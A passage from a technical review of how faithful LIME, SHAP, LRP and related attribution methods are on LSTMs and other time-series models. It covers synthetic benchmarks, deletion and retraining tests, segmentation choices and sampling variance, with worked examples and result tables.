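| LRP, all credit to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| LRP, equal halves | 54.1% | 42.3% | 0.08 | −0.29 |

Contextual decomposition splits the hidden state into the part that comes from a chosen input and the part from everything else. Like occlusion, it passed the addition test but failed the subtraction test. Unlike addition, subtraction requires the network to keep track of which number came first, so the LSTM has to make real use of its gates.

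Arras and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, because they limited the comparison to methods that need only the trained network and one input. This excluded methods that rely on sampling or on fitting a second model. LIME and SHAP may still share occlusion's problem, because they also alter inputs. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion disrupted the LSTM because the training data had no sequences with only one number to subtract. The training data also had no timesteps with zeros in both features, so replacing even an irrelevant number can disrupt the network.

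KernelSHAP with zeros as replacements would include the same altered sequences as occlusion, and many with more zeros. Taking whole timesteps from a background set would avoid the double zeros. But only two of the 13 or 14 steps count, so a number that counts would usually be replaced by one that doesn't, again leaving the network with a single number to subtract. LIME's default sampler could make both features non-zero at once, which never happens in real sequences.

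A method that passes this test may still fail on larger networks. Arras and colleagues report in their chapter on explaining LSTMs that LRP's results on the same task got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the gates had also begun to store the numbers. LRP misses information stored in a gate when it gives all the credit to the signal.

The chapter demonstrates this with a game in which coins earn a reward only after the player has picked up a moneybag. A simplified LSTM learned to predict the total reward by opening its input gate to coins that came after the moneybag. LRP gave the moneybag a score of zero when it assigned all credit to the signal. The rules that shared credit with the gate detected the moneybag, although they had failed the arithmetic test. No single rule is therefore safe for every network, and DeepSHAP implementations also have to choose one for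 gates. For a perfect predictor and three coins worth 1 each, with "not collected" as the replacement, exact Shapley values would be 1.5 for the moneybag and 0.5 for each coin.

### Seventy artificial datasets

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested SHAP methods directly in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each artificial window had 50 timesteps and 50 features, or 2,500 entries, filled with values from one of seven random processes. To mark the class, they added 1 to a block of entries in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. The block could be large or small, fixed or moving, and cover a few timesteps or a few features. In some datasets, the class depended on the block's position instead of the sign of the change. Ten layouts and seven processes gave 70 datasets. They also included images of handwritten digits, with one axis treated as time.

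The networks were an LSTM, an LSTM that can look back at earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. The ten explanation methods included GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and Shapley value sampling, but not LIME or KernelSHAP. Shapley value sampling adds entries in random orders and averages the changes in output. The reported results come from networks that classified more than 95% of windows correctly.

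Ismail and colleagues ranked the entries by score and marked the top ones as important until they held a chosen share of the total score. They then calculated two measures:

precision = score of the informative entries marked important / score of all entries marked important

recall = score of the informative entries marked important / score of all informative entries

Suppose four entries score 5, 3, 1 and 1, only the first and last are informative, and the explanation marks the top two as important. Weighted by score, precision is 5/8, or 0.63, and recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Counting each entry equally would give 1/2 for both. If the last entry had scored 0 instead of 1, weighted recall would rise to 1, even though the explanation would still miss half of the informative entries.

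The methods found the right timesteps more reliably than the right features. If one feature scored highly at some timestep, nearly all the other features at that timestep did too, so recall for features was very high and precision very low. The type of network affected the results more than the explanation method did, and no method was clearly best. When Ismail and colleagues rearranged the data into a single long series, the same methods worked well, so they blame the mixing of time and features in the input. They leave the exact mechanism open.

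Ismail and colleagues also replaced the entries marked important with fresh random values and measured the fall in accuracy. For LSTMs, the accuracy curves looked almost the same as those for random scores. They conclude that LSTMs are very hard to interpret with any of these methods. But they note that a flat curve does not prove the scores are wrong, because the remaining entries may be enough for a correct answer. A steep fall in accuracy was also a poor guide, because the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall.

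### Scoring time first and features second

Because the methods located timesteps better than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any explanation method:

1. Set all features at one timestep to zero, explain the altered window, and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. This total is the timestep's relevance.
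2. Repeat for every timestep, and keep those whose relevance exceeds a threshold.
3. For each remaining timestep, set one feature at a time to zero and calculate the feature's relevance in the same way.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the score of an entry.

On the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve for plain gradients from 0.33 to 0.40 when the block was fixed in the middle, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when it moved. DeepSHAP without rescaling scored 0.34 and 0.29 in the same two cases. Even the rescaled scores are far from 1. Across the other networks, including LSTMs, Ismail and colleagues report that rescaling made the charts clearer for most methods, but not for GradientSHAP or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

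Rescaling requires many more explanations. If five of 50 timesteps pass the threshold, a window with 50 features needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 altered explanations, which is feasible with gradients but hardly with KernelSHAP. A faster version needs only 100 because it calculates one relevance for each timestep and one for each feature over the whole window. But it cannot represent some simple patterns. If a network uses rainfall on day 10 and temperature on day 20, with equal relevance, the products assign just as much relevance to temperature on day 10 and rainfall on day 20. This problem does not show up with rectangular blocks, like many of those in the test data.

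Rescaled scores also measure how much the explanation changes, rather than the prediction. They have no sign and do not add up to the prediction minus the reference output, so they are no longer Shapley values even if the original scores were.

### LIME on a recurrent network

In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested their own method, FIT, against others including LIME and GradientSHAP on recurrent networks. They used three artificial datasets with three features each. In the first, the label changes to 1 when a spike appears in one feature. In the other two, the process that generates the data switches between states, and the feature that determines the label changes with the state. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve.

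| Method | Spikes | Changing states | Changing states, more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A second measure is the probability that an important entry ranks above an unimportant one. LIME scored 0.93 for spikes. It ranked the true spike above most other entries, but so few entries were important that even a small proportion of unimportant ones ranked above the spike made its precision low. On the two datasets with changing states, LIME and GradientSHAP scored between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

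These results are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they appear. Tonekaboni and colleagues applied LIME separately at every timestep, and they note that its designers did not intend it for scoring importance over time. In the first dataset with changing states, the right answer marks an entry as important only when the state changes, although the relevant feature continues to determine the label afterwards. This favors FIT, which explains changes in a prediction. SHAP explains the prediction itself, so a faithful SHAP explanation could credit the feature throughout the state and be marked wrong.

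### Newer tests and reusable data

Most later tests do not use recurrent networks. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) compared twelve explanation methods with their own interpretable model on four artificial datasets. They applied LIME and the SHAP methods to a convolutional network. The figures are again areas under the precision–recall curve.

| Method | Frequency sums | Pattern combinations, one feature | Pattern combinations, several features | Low-variance stretch |
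|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

LIME and KernelSHAP barely beat random scores. One likely cause is that both methods have to estimate scores for many separate timesteps from a limited sample of altered windows. LIMESegment, which alters whole segments, reached 0.76 on the one dataset where Pandey and colleagues could apply it, compared with 0.26 for ordinary LIME. The SHAP methods that use gradients or internal activity did much better than KernelSHAP here, but they did not have to pass credit through an LSTM's gates.

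Researchers have also made such data easier to reuse. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) provides 60 datasets with one feature and 60 with 50 features, generated by the procedure of Ismail and colleagues. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a software package that builds each series by adding a pattern, such as a peak or a burst of oscillation, to a background of noise or a trend. It records where the pattern lies and checks explanations against that location. Its measures include the share of the total score that falls inside the marked stretch and the pointing game, which, like the test by Poerner and colleagues, checks only whether the highest score falls there. The package works with explanations of any model, so it could be used with an LSTM, but Baer does not report testing any explanation methods.

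### Informative inputs and used inputs

Researchers who plant a pattern in the data know where the information is, and they usually assume that an accurate network must use it. Baer warns that this assumption can fail if generating the data leaves other differences between the classes. Suppose only one class contains a tall bump, and the user standardises each series after adding it. The bump raises the series' mean and spread, so standardising shifts and compresses all the other values. A network could then recognise the class from timesteps labelled uninformative.

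Even without such shortcuts, a network may need only a fraction of the planted information. In the simplest data of Ismail and colleagues, the entries are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, with 1 added to each informative entry in one class and subtracted in the other. The sign of the average of three informative entries gives the right class 96% of the time. The large blocks contain more than 875 informative entries, so a network could pass the 95% accuracy threshold while ignoring nearly all of them. If it used only three, a faithful explanation would highlight only those three.

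Weighted recall is fair to such an explanation, because informative entries with a score of zero do not lower it. But an explanation that listed only three entries would also get a perfect score if the network used all 875. Ismail and colleagues recognise that a network may not need every informative feature, so they also measured accuracy after replacing entries. When hundreds of entries contain the same information, that test cannot show which of them the network used.

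The marked stretch can also leave out timesteps the network uses. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, trained two convolutional networks on series of 150 timesteps. In some datasets, the same pattern lasted 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. They tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. In seven of their eight datasets, explanations matched the marked stretch better for the class with the longer or stronger pattern. One possible reason is that the network recognises a short pattern partly by the fact that it does not continue, and the steps that show this lie outside the marked stretch.

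### LSTMs built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of LSTMs by hand, so that the networks solve their tasks perfectly and their workings are fully known. This makes it possible to tell which inputs a network uses, not just which inputs are informative. Hao tested occlusion, LRP and three gradient methods, and each gave wrong scores for at least one network. These networks are especially hard for gradient methods because their gates are almost completely open or shut, probably more so than in most trained LSTMs.

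One of the LSTMs reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. The last unclosed bracket determines the answer. All three gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave every bracket a score of zero because the network's activation functions had saturated. GradientSHAP relies on the same kind of gradient, so it would probably fail too. LRP gave the last unclosed bracket the highest score whenever there was one.

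Two other LSTMs use different methods to check whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed later by a "b". The string "aacb" passes because of its "b" and either of its "a"s, while the "c" is irrelevant. The first LSTM keeps counts of letters and pairs in its cell state. The second records what it has found so far in its hidden state, and its forget gate clears the cell state at every step. Both give the right answer for every string, but occlusion's scores for the two were very different.

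Hao did not test SHAP, but the exact Shapley values for this string are easy to compute if each letter is a player, zeros replace the missing letters, and the output is 1 for a string that passes.

| | First a | Second a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with counters | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| LSTM that records its progress | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the LSTM with counters, a zero adds nothing. The output is 1 when the "b" and at least one "a" are present, and the scores reflect this. In the other LSTM, a zero resets the hidden state to its starting value, which erases all earlier inputs from memory. The output is then 1 only if the second "a", the "c" and the "b" are all present, and these three letters share the credit equally. The irrelevant "c" gets as much credit as the "b" because replacing it with zero erases both "a"s from memory.

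Replacing removed letters with other letters would prevent this, because every altered string would then be an ordinary string. Both LSTMs classify ordinary strings correctly, so their Shapley values would be identical.

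## Can faithfulness be measured when the right answer is unknown?

When nobody knows which inputs a network uses, researchers can measure faithfulness only indirectly. The usual test replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the network's output changes. Such tests can distinguish a useful ranking from a random one, but their results also depend on the replacement value, on the predicted class and on whether positive and negative effects cancel. The remedies for these problems require a lot of computation or introduce new biases.

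### A deletion curve worked by hand

A deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the entries or timesteps by score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked one, run the network and record its output.
3. Continue down the ranking, keeping the earlier replacements in place.
4. Plot the output against the share of inputs replaced, and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the output fell sooner.

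Suppose the recurrence hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ reads the inputs 8, 16, 4 and 3. Its output is 10, and the inputs contribute 1, 4, 2 and 3 relative to zero. Replacing them with zeros in different orders gives these curves:

| Order of replacement | None replaced | One | Two | Three | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Largest sensitivity first | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
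| Random, on average | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Smallest contribution first | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6.25 |

The sensitivities are just as true of this network as the contributions, but they do worse because a deletion test measures contribution.

Some researchers compare the first and last rows using the degradation score, which is the average gap between the curve that starts with the lowest-ranked inputs and the curve that starts with the highest-ranked ones. Here the gaps are 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the score is 2.5. For a classifier's probabilities, the score lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that the order made no difference on average.

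An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. For a linear network, it adds no information to a deletion test, because the insertion curve is the deletion curve upside down. The two tests differ when inputs interact. If the output is the maximum of a reading and its copy, deleting one of them changes nothing, while inserting one restores the whole output. If the output is their product, deleting one removes the whole output, while inserting one restores nothing.

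A faithfulness-correlation test replaces many random sets of inputs and correlates each set's total score with the fall in output. Exact contributions in a linear network reach a correlation of 1, but a correct explanation can score below 1 when inputs interact. For example, if a network outputs the maximum of a reading and its copy, the exact Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 reach only 0.82 over the four possible sets, because removing either input alone doesn't change the output. The correlation and deletion tests can also rank different explanation methods first, as they did on the real data in MotionBench-XAI.

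### When the test shares the explainer's replacement

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output in a deletion test may change because the model never saw inputs like the altered ones in training. In a recurrent network, one unfamiliar input can disturb every later hidden state, so a large drop in the output may reflect that disturbance more than the importance of the replaced reading.

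A deletion test cannot detect this error if it uses the same replacement as the explainer. In the hand-built LSTM that loses its memory when it reads a zero, the irrelevant letter "c" had a Shapley value of 1/3. A deletion test with zeros would seem to confirm that score, because replacing the "c" with zero changes the output.

Even without such damage, a shared replacement gives an explainer an advantage. In the four-step example, the Shapley values relative to zero are 1, 4, 2 and 3. Relative to a replacement value of 3, they are 0.625, 3.25, 0.5 and 0. Both sets are correct, but each does better on the test that uses its own replacement:

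| Explanation | Area, deletion with zeros | Area, deletion with threes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values relative to zero | 3.75 | 6.89 |
| Shapley values relative to three | 4.75 | 6.58 |

Only the areas within a column are comparable, because the curves in the two columns end at different outputs.

On real data, the choice of replacement values can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on two convolutional networks. For one network on the Wafer dataset, occlusion had a degradation score of 0.278 when the test replaced inputs with zeros, higher than GradientSHAP's 0.050. With random noise, GradientSHAP scored 0.177 and occlusion scored −0.204. Occlusion's negative score means that the inputs it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest.

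### Effects that cancel

Replacing several inputs together can hide their effects. In the earlier example with inputs 8, −4 and 1, whose contributions are 2, −2 and 1, replacing the first two inputs with zeros leaves the output at 1, even though they have the largest effects. An explanation that wrongly ranked the first and last inputs highest would score better, because replacing those two changes the output from 1 to −2.

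Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose adding up the changes after each replacement instead of comparing only the first and last outputs. Their cumulative prediction difference, or CPD, is

CPD = Σ from k = 0 to K − 1 of ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

F gives the probabilities of all the classes, xₖ is the input after replacing the k entries with the largest absolute scores, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. In the example, which has a single output, replacing entries in the order of the correct ranking changes the output from 1 to −1 and back to 1, for a total of 4. Using the wrong ranking changes it from 1 to 0 and then to −2, for a total of 3. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, replaces the lowest-ranked entries first, so smaller totals are better.

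Jang and colleagues' main tests use a single-layer GRU. The table gives results for predicting deaths among hospital patients, with zeros as the replacement values. TIMING, their variant of Integrated Gradients, scales random segments down to zero and leaves the rest of the window at its real values. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn which entries to mask.

| Method | Predictions kept after replacing the top 20% (lower is better) | CPD for the top 50 entries (higher is better) |
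|---|---|---|
| LIME | 98.8% | 0.071 |
| DeepLIFT | 97.4% | 0.142 |
| GradientSHAP | 97.5% | 0.327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |

ContraLSP has the best result in the first column and the worst in the second. A further experiment shows how much the first column depends on signs. When Integrated Gradients ranked entries by absolute score, 97.4% of predictions survived replacement of the top 10%. When it ranked them by signed score, with entries supporting the prediction first, only 85.5% survived. Both rankings used the same scores, so the explanation was equally faithful in each case. The signed ranking is reasonable for someone who wants only the supporting evidence, but comparing it with a ranking that mixes both signs is unfair.

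LIME's CPD is low on some GRU tasks but not others. On one artificial dataset it scored 0.195, compared with 0.208 for TIMING, and on another it had the highest score, 0.163.

CPD still depends on the replacement value. TIMING and Integrated Gradients both measure contributions relative to zero. When Jang and colleagues replaced 10% of the entries in the hospital data with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597 and GradientSHAP 0.522. When they used averages instead, both scored 0.250. TIMING kept a clear lead on some other datasets, so using the same replacement value as the metric does not explain all of its success. CPD also counts every change in the output, including erratic changes caused by unfamiliar inputs, which no longer cancel out.

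### When only one class responds

A network may associate the replacement value with a class. Suppose a classifier associates a flat signal with a healthy engine. Replacing a faulty engine's readings with zeros makes the engine look healthy, so the predicted probability of a fault falls. For a healthy engine, the same replacements raise the probability of the predicted class instead of lowering it, so even a perfect explanation appears to fail the test.

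Baer and colleagues give this as the likely reason for what they call class-dependent effects. On the FordA dataset, GradientSHAP had an average degradation score of 0.149 for one of the convolutional networks when zeros replaced the original values. To expose differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class averages, and here it reduced the score to 0.000. The sample had equal numbers from each class, so one class must have scored about 0.30 and the other about zero.

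The penalty shows that the average is misleading but not why. The explanations might be worse for one class, or the replacement might be unable to change that class's predictions. Baer and colleagues investigated this with the artificial data described earlier. Explanations usually matched the planted pattern better for the class with the longer or stronger version, but the degradation score was higher for the other class in six of the eight datasets. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the degradation score and the match to the planted pattern ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

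Because this correlation is weak, a good deletion score does not establish that an explanation found the informative timesteps. The deletion test could still be right, since the networks may have used only part of the planted pattern.

### Retraining after every removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester explains every training and test example and removes the highest-ranked share of inputs from each. The tester then trains a new network on the altered data, so that such inputs are familiar to it, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs contained information that the new network could not get from the remaining inputs.

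ROAR takes a lot of computation because it trains separate networks for each combination of explanation method and removal level. The paper trains five networks per combination, so comparing ten methods at five levels would take 250 networks. ROAR also requires an explanation for every training example, which adds further computation for methods that run the model thousands of times per explanation.

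ROAR also scores a series of retrained models rather than the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that it therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. If the original network used only today's temperature, a faithful explanation would rank that input first. Once that input is removed, a retrained network could recover nearly the same information from yesterday's temperature, and accuracy would barely change. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed, which is a serious problem for slowly changing time series.

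A better ROAR score does not guarantee that an explanation contains more information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two random binary inputs and a label that always equals the first. An explainer might rank the first input highest for some models and the second for others. If its explanations are replaced with a fixed ranking that always puts the first input on top, ROAR removes the only useful input every time, so the score improves even though the explanation no longer depends on the model.

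Song and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred explanations with a filter that had no access to the image or the model and so could add no information about either. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because of the shape of the removed area. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate when half was removed as one random rectangle.

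When an explanation gives one score to a whole segment of a time series, a deletion test with retraining removes neighbouring values together. The explanation may then do better than one with scattered scores simply because no neighbours are left to fill the gap. Deletion tests without retraining could have the same bias, and testing a ranking of randomly placed blocks would help to measure it.

### Training with noise

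InterpretTime, a test that Turbé and colleagues published in 2023, needs less retraining. It adds noise to the training data so that the network learns to handle corrupted inputs, then uses that one network to compare all the explanation methods. For a recurrent network, this training would include some interrupted histories. However, the results apply to the noise-trained network, and a network already in use without such training may behave differently.

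*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* describes the procedure. At each of several thresholds, InterpretTime replaces either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked values with random draws and calculates

relative fall = (original probability − new probability) / original probability

InterpretTime measures a fall relative to the starting value, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as 0.75. One summary measure shows how well the explanation identified the most important values, and another balances this against how well it identified unimportant ones. InterpretTime ignores inputs with negative scores.

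The 2025 comparison left out the noise training because it lowered the accuracy of classifiers that were not deep networks. Without it, the results depended heavily on the replacement method. For a classifier of weightlifting movements, explanations that used zeros for missing inputs did better under two of the test's four replacement methods, and explanations that used training averages did better under the other two.

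The comparison also used AUC Difference, which subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It ranks inputs by absolute score and takes replacement values from the average series of an opposing class. On recordings of people drawing or pointing a simulated gun, explanations based on training averages scored better on AUC Difference, while those based on zeros scored better on InterpretTime.

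### GroupSegment-SHAP on a bidirectional LSTM

Kim and Park ran one of the few deletion tests of several SHAP methods on the same recurrent network. Their main experiments use a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and four datasets: smartphone recordings of human activity, measurements from an electricity transformer, electrocardiograms, and financial data used to predict the next day's return on the S&P 500.

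One evaluation compares methods with different players by dividing each player's score equally among its entries. It then replaces the highest-scoring entries with feature averages and measures how much the network's loss, or prediction error, increases as more entries are replaced. The result is the area under the curve of loss increase, and a larger area indicates a more faithful explanation.

| Method | Activity | Transformer load | Electrocardiograms | S&P 500 (× 10⁻⁵) |
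|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.523 | 10.344 | 0.066 | 1.18 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.098 | 2.41 |
| WindowSHAP | 1.912 | 17.344 | 0.087 | 1.62 |
| TSHAP | 3.089 | 24.411 | 0.087 | 3.24 |
| SequenceSHAP | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.132 | 3.70 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.171 | 5.94 |

TSHAP uses sliding windows as players. GroupSegment-SHAP beat the next-best method by a statistically significant margin on all four datasets. It also came first when Kim and Park replaced the LSTM with a transformer or Mamba, another type of sequence model.

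KernelSHAP's low scores may come from too few samples. An activity window has 1,152 entries, which GroupSegment-SHAP reduces to about 36 players. Kim and Park gave all the methods the same sampling budget, which ranged from 10 to 50 altered windows in their runtime tests. Even 50 would be far too few for KernelSHAP to determine 1,152 attribution scores.

The budget also seems to mean different things for different methods. GroupSegment-SHAP draws M random orderings of the players and runs the network roughly once per player in each ordering, so M = 50 with 36 players takes about 1,800 runs. The reported times are consistent with this interpretation. At M = 50, KernelSHAP took 0.022 seconds per activity window and GroupSegment-SHAP took 0.176. The comparison therefore shows that KernelSHAP does badly on single entries with a small budget, but not how well exact Shapley values for those entries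 would do.

GroupSegment-SHAP's lead over SequenceSHAP is more informative because both methods group entries, but it is also smaller and could partly reflect the shapes of the removed blocks. Scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. In a separate comparison of ways to group features, GroupSegment-SHAP scored 3.225 on the activity data, less than SequenceSHAP's 3.453 in the main test.

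Jang and colleagues object to tests based on accuracy because these tests use the true label to answer a question about the model. The same objection applies to tests based on loss. The LSTM classified only 76% of the electrocardiograms correctly. When it is wrong, removing the readings behind its mistake can reduce the loss, so an explanation that faithfully identifies those readings can score worse.

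Kim and Park also tested which part of their method produced the gain. They replaced its data-driven segments with the same number of fixed ones, and its feature groups with single features. The results for the transformer data were:

| Features | Segment borders | Deletion score | Average number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by dependence | Where the distribution changes | 25.86 | 24 |
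| Grouped by dependence | Fixed | 23.25 | 24 |
| Single | Fixed | 20.79 | 41 |
| Single | Where the distribution changes | 18.15 | 41 |

Data-driven borders helped when features were grouped and hurt when they were not. Grouping helped with or without data-driven borders, but it also reduced the number of players. In the separate comparison of groupings, random groups scored 16.24, single features 22.11 and dependence-based groups 28.34. There were as many random groups as dependence-based ones, so having fewer players does not by itself explain the benefit.

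Deletion tests don't show which inputs a correct explanation should highlight, so Kim and Park also tested their method, GroupSegment-SHAP, on artificial data with 100 timesteps and 12 features. They made the target depend on one or two planted blocks, each a group of features over one time segment. They scored each explanation by dividing the number of entries that were both highlighted and planted by the number that were either. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, SequenceSHAP 0.324 and KernelSHAP 0.080. If the highlighted and planted areas are the same size, a score of 0.403 means that they share about 57% of their entries. Kim and Park warn that this test may favour GroupSegment-SHAP, because it assigns importance to blocks with the same structure as the planted ones.

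### The number and length of segments

In the 2025 comparison of eight segmentation methods, equal segments usually performed best. The comparison used four classifiers, none of them recurrent: a residual convolutional network, a random forest, and two that apply a simple classifier to automatically extracted features. Across five datasets, the number of segments affected the quality of SHAP explanations more than how their borders were chosen.

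The comparison also showed that dividing each segment's score by its length is a simple improvement when segments differ in length. Deletion tests need a score for each timestep, and some earlier work gave every timestep the full score of its segment. Suppose a segment of 20 timesteps scores 0.6 and a segment of two scores 0.3. Copying the scores ranks all 20 timesteps in the long segment first. Dividing by length gives those timesteps 0.03 each and the other two 0.15 each, so the test replaces the two in the short segment first. The divided scores still add up to the segment's Shapley value.

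Dividing the scores improved the results in most cases, especially for methods that produced both very long and very short segments. It made practically no difference with segments of equal length, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Huang and colleagues found an exception to the case for equal-length segments. When they replaced the lowest-ranked timesteps on two real datasets, a transformer kept more of its performance with their learned segments than with equal ones. Their method learns shapes that help distinguish the classes, whereas the seven alternatives to equal segments in the 2025 comparison detected changes in the series without using the class labels.

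### An LSTM that predicts business outcomes

*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, July 2026) tested segments on an LSTM trained to predict how a business process would end from its first 30 events. One dataset contained loan applications that ended in acceptance or cancellation.

The study used KernelSHAP with three kinds of player: single events, segments based on changes in the distribution of events, and segments based on control flow, meaning which activity usually follows which. The control-flow method places borders at unusual transitions. It produced an average of six to nine segments per application, depending on the outcome and on whether the prediction was right.

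The test replaced the highest-ranked players, which covered about 40% of the events, with averages from 100 training cases. It then replaced the low-ranked players instead. The table shows the relative change in the network's output, its estimated probability of cancellation.

| Players | Predicted acceptance, top-ranked replaced | Predicted acceptance, low-ranked replaced | Predicted cancellation, top-ranked replaced | Predicted cancellation, low-ranked replaced |
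|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.909 | 0.525 | 0.832 | 0.005 |
| Distribution-based segments | 1.352 | 0.329 | 0.773 | 0.005 |
| Control-flow segments | 1.278 | 0.233 | 0.769 | 0.008 |

For predicted cancellations, all three kinds of explanation separated influential events from the rest. Replacing the top-ranked events changed the output by more than three-quarters, while replacing the others changed it by less than 1%. Single events did slightly better than segments, and Sahatova and colleagues conclude that using segments sacrifices some faithfulness to make explanations easier to understand.

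The results for predicted acceptances are harder to interpret. Segments appear to do better than single events, but the network's output for these cases is close to zero, so a tiny change is large in relative terms. If the probability of cancellation rises from 0.02 to 0.045, the relative change is 1.25, yet the network still firmly predicts acceptance. Sahatova and colleagues reported the classes separately because Baer and colleagues had found class-dependent effects. A single average over both classes would have mixed large changes in the network's predictions with changes that may have had no practical effect.

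## Why do repeated runs give different explanations, and what does that do to trust?

Two runs of LIME or SHAP can give different explanations for the same prediction because each run draws its own random sample of altered windows. Larger samples reduce this variation, but not the differences caused by changing the explainer's settings or retraining the network. They also don't correct errors that every run shares, so a perfectly repeatable explanation may still be unfaithful.

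### Four sources of variation

Random sampling affects LIME and every version of SHAP that cannot evaluate all coalitions. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of altered windows sampled, so sampling four times as many halves the error.

The choice of background windows is a separate source of error in SHAP. Suppose the recurrence hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ takes daily temperatures as input, and these vary across the training windows with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The marginal Shapley value of the last input is its difference from the background average. With 100 randomly chosen background windows, that average has a standard error of 0.5 °C, and so does the score. Sampling more coalitions does not reduce this error, but using 10,000 background windows cuts it to 0.05 °C. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets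 gave deep learning models more consistent SHAP values and rankings. It recommends using the largest set that is computationally practical, even the whole training set. Taking the background windows only from January would also change the scores, but because the inputs would be compared with a different average, not because of sampling error.

Two analysts who choose different kernel widths, segment borders or numbers of reported columns may get different explanations however many samples they draw. Settings also affect sampling noise. *GLIME* (2023) gives a formula for a number of samples that is proven to be enough for a stable LIME explanation. It contains the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. This factor is about 55 at a width of 1 and 8.9 million at a width of 0.5. Each additional column multiplies the number of samples by at least 16, so for 500 columns the number has more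 than 600 digits. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but it shows why narrow kernels and long flattened windows make LIME unstable.

Retraining is different because it changes the network being explained. If yesterday's temperature is nearly the same as today's, one network may use only today's and another only yesterday's, with almost identical forecasts. Faithful explanations of the two networks will then attribute the forecast to different days. Averaging the explanations gives each day half the credit, which is wrong for both networks, and more samples only make the difference clearer. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) relates this problem to the Rashomon effect, in which different models fit the same data about equally well. It concludes that LIME and SHAP are a doubtful basis for claims about how inputs affect real-world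 outcomes. An explanation can still be faithful to the network it describes.

| Source of variation | Do more altered windows reduce it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes | More samples, or averaging several runs |
| Choice of background windows | No | A larger background set |
| Explainer settings | No | Reporting the settings and trying alternatives |
| Retraining the network | No | Explaining each network separately |

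### How often two timesteps swap places

Suppose two timesteps have true scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and each run adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each score. The error in the difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042, about twice the true difference of 0.02. A single run therefore puts the timesteps in the wrong order about 32% of the time, and two runs give different orders about 43% of the time.

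Averaging the scores over several runs helps:

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 32% |
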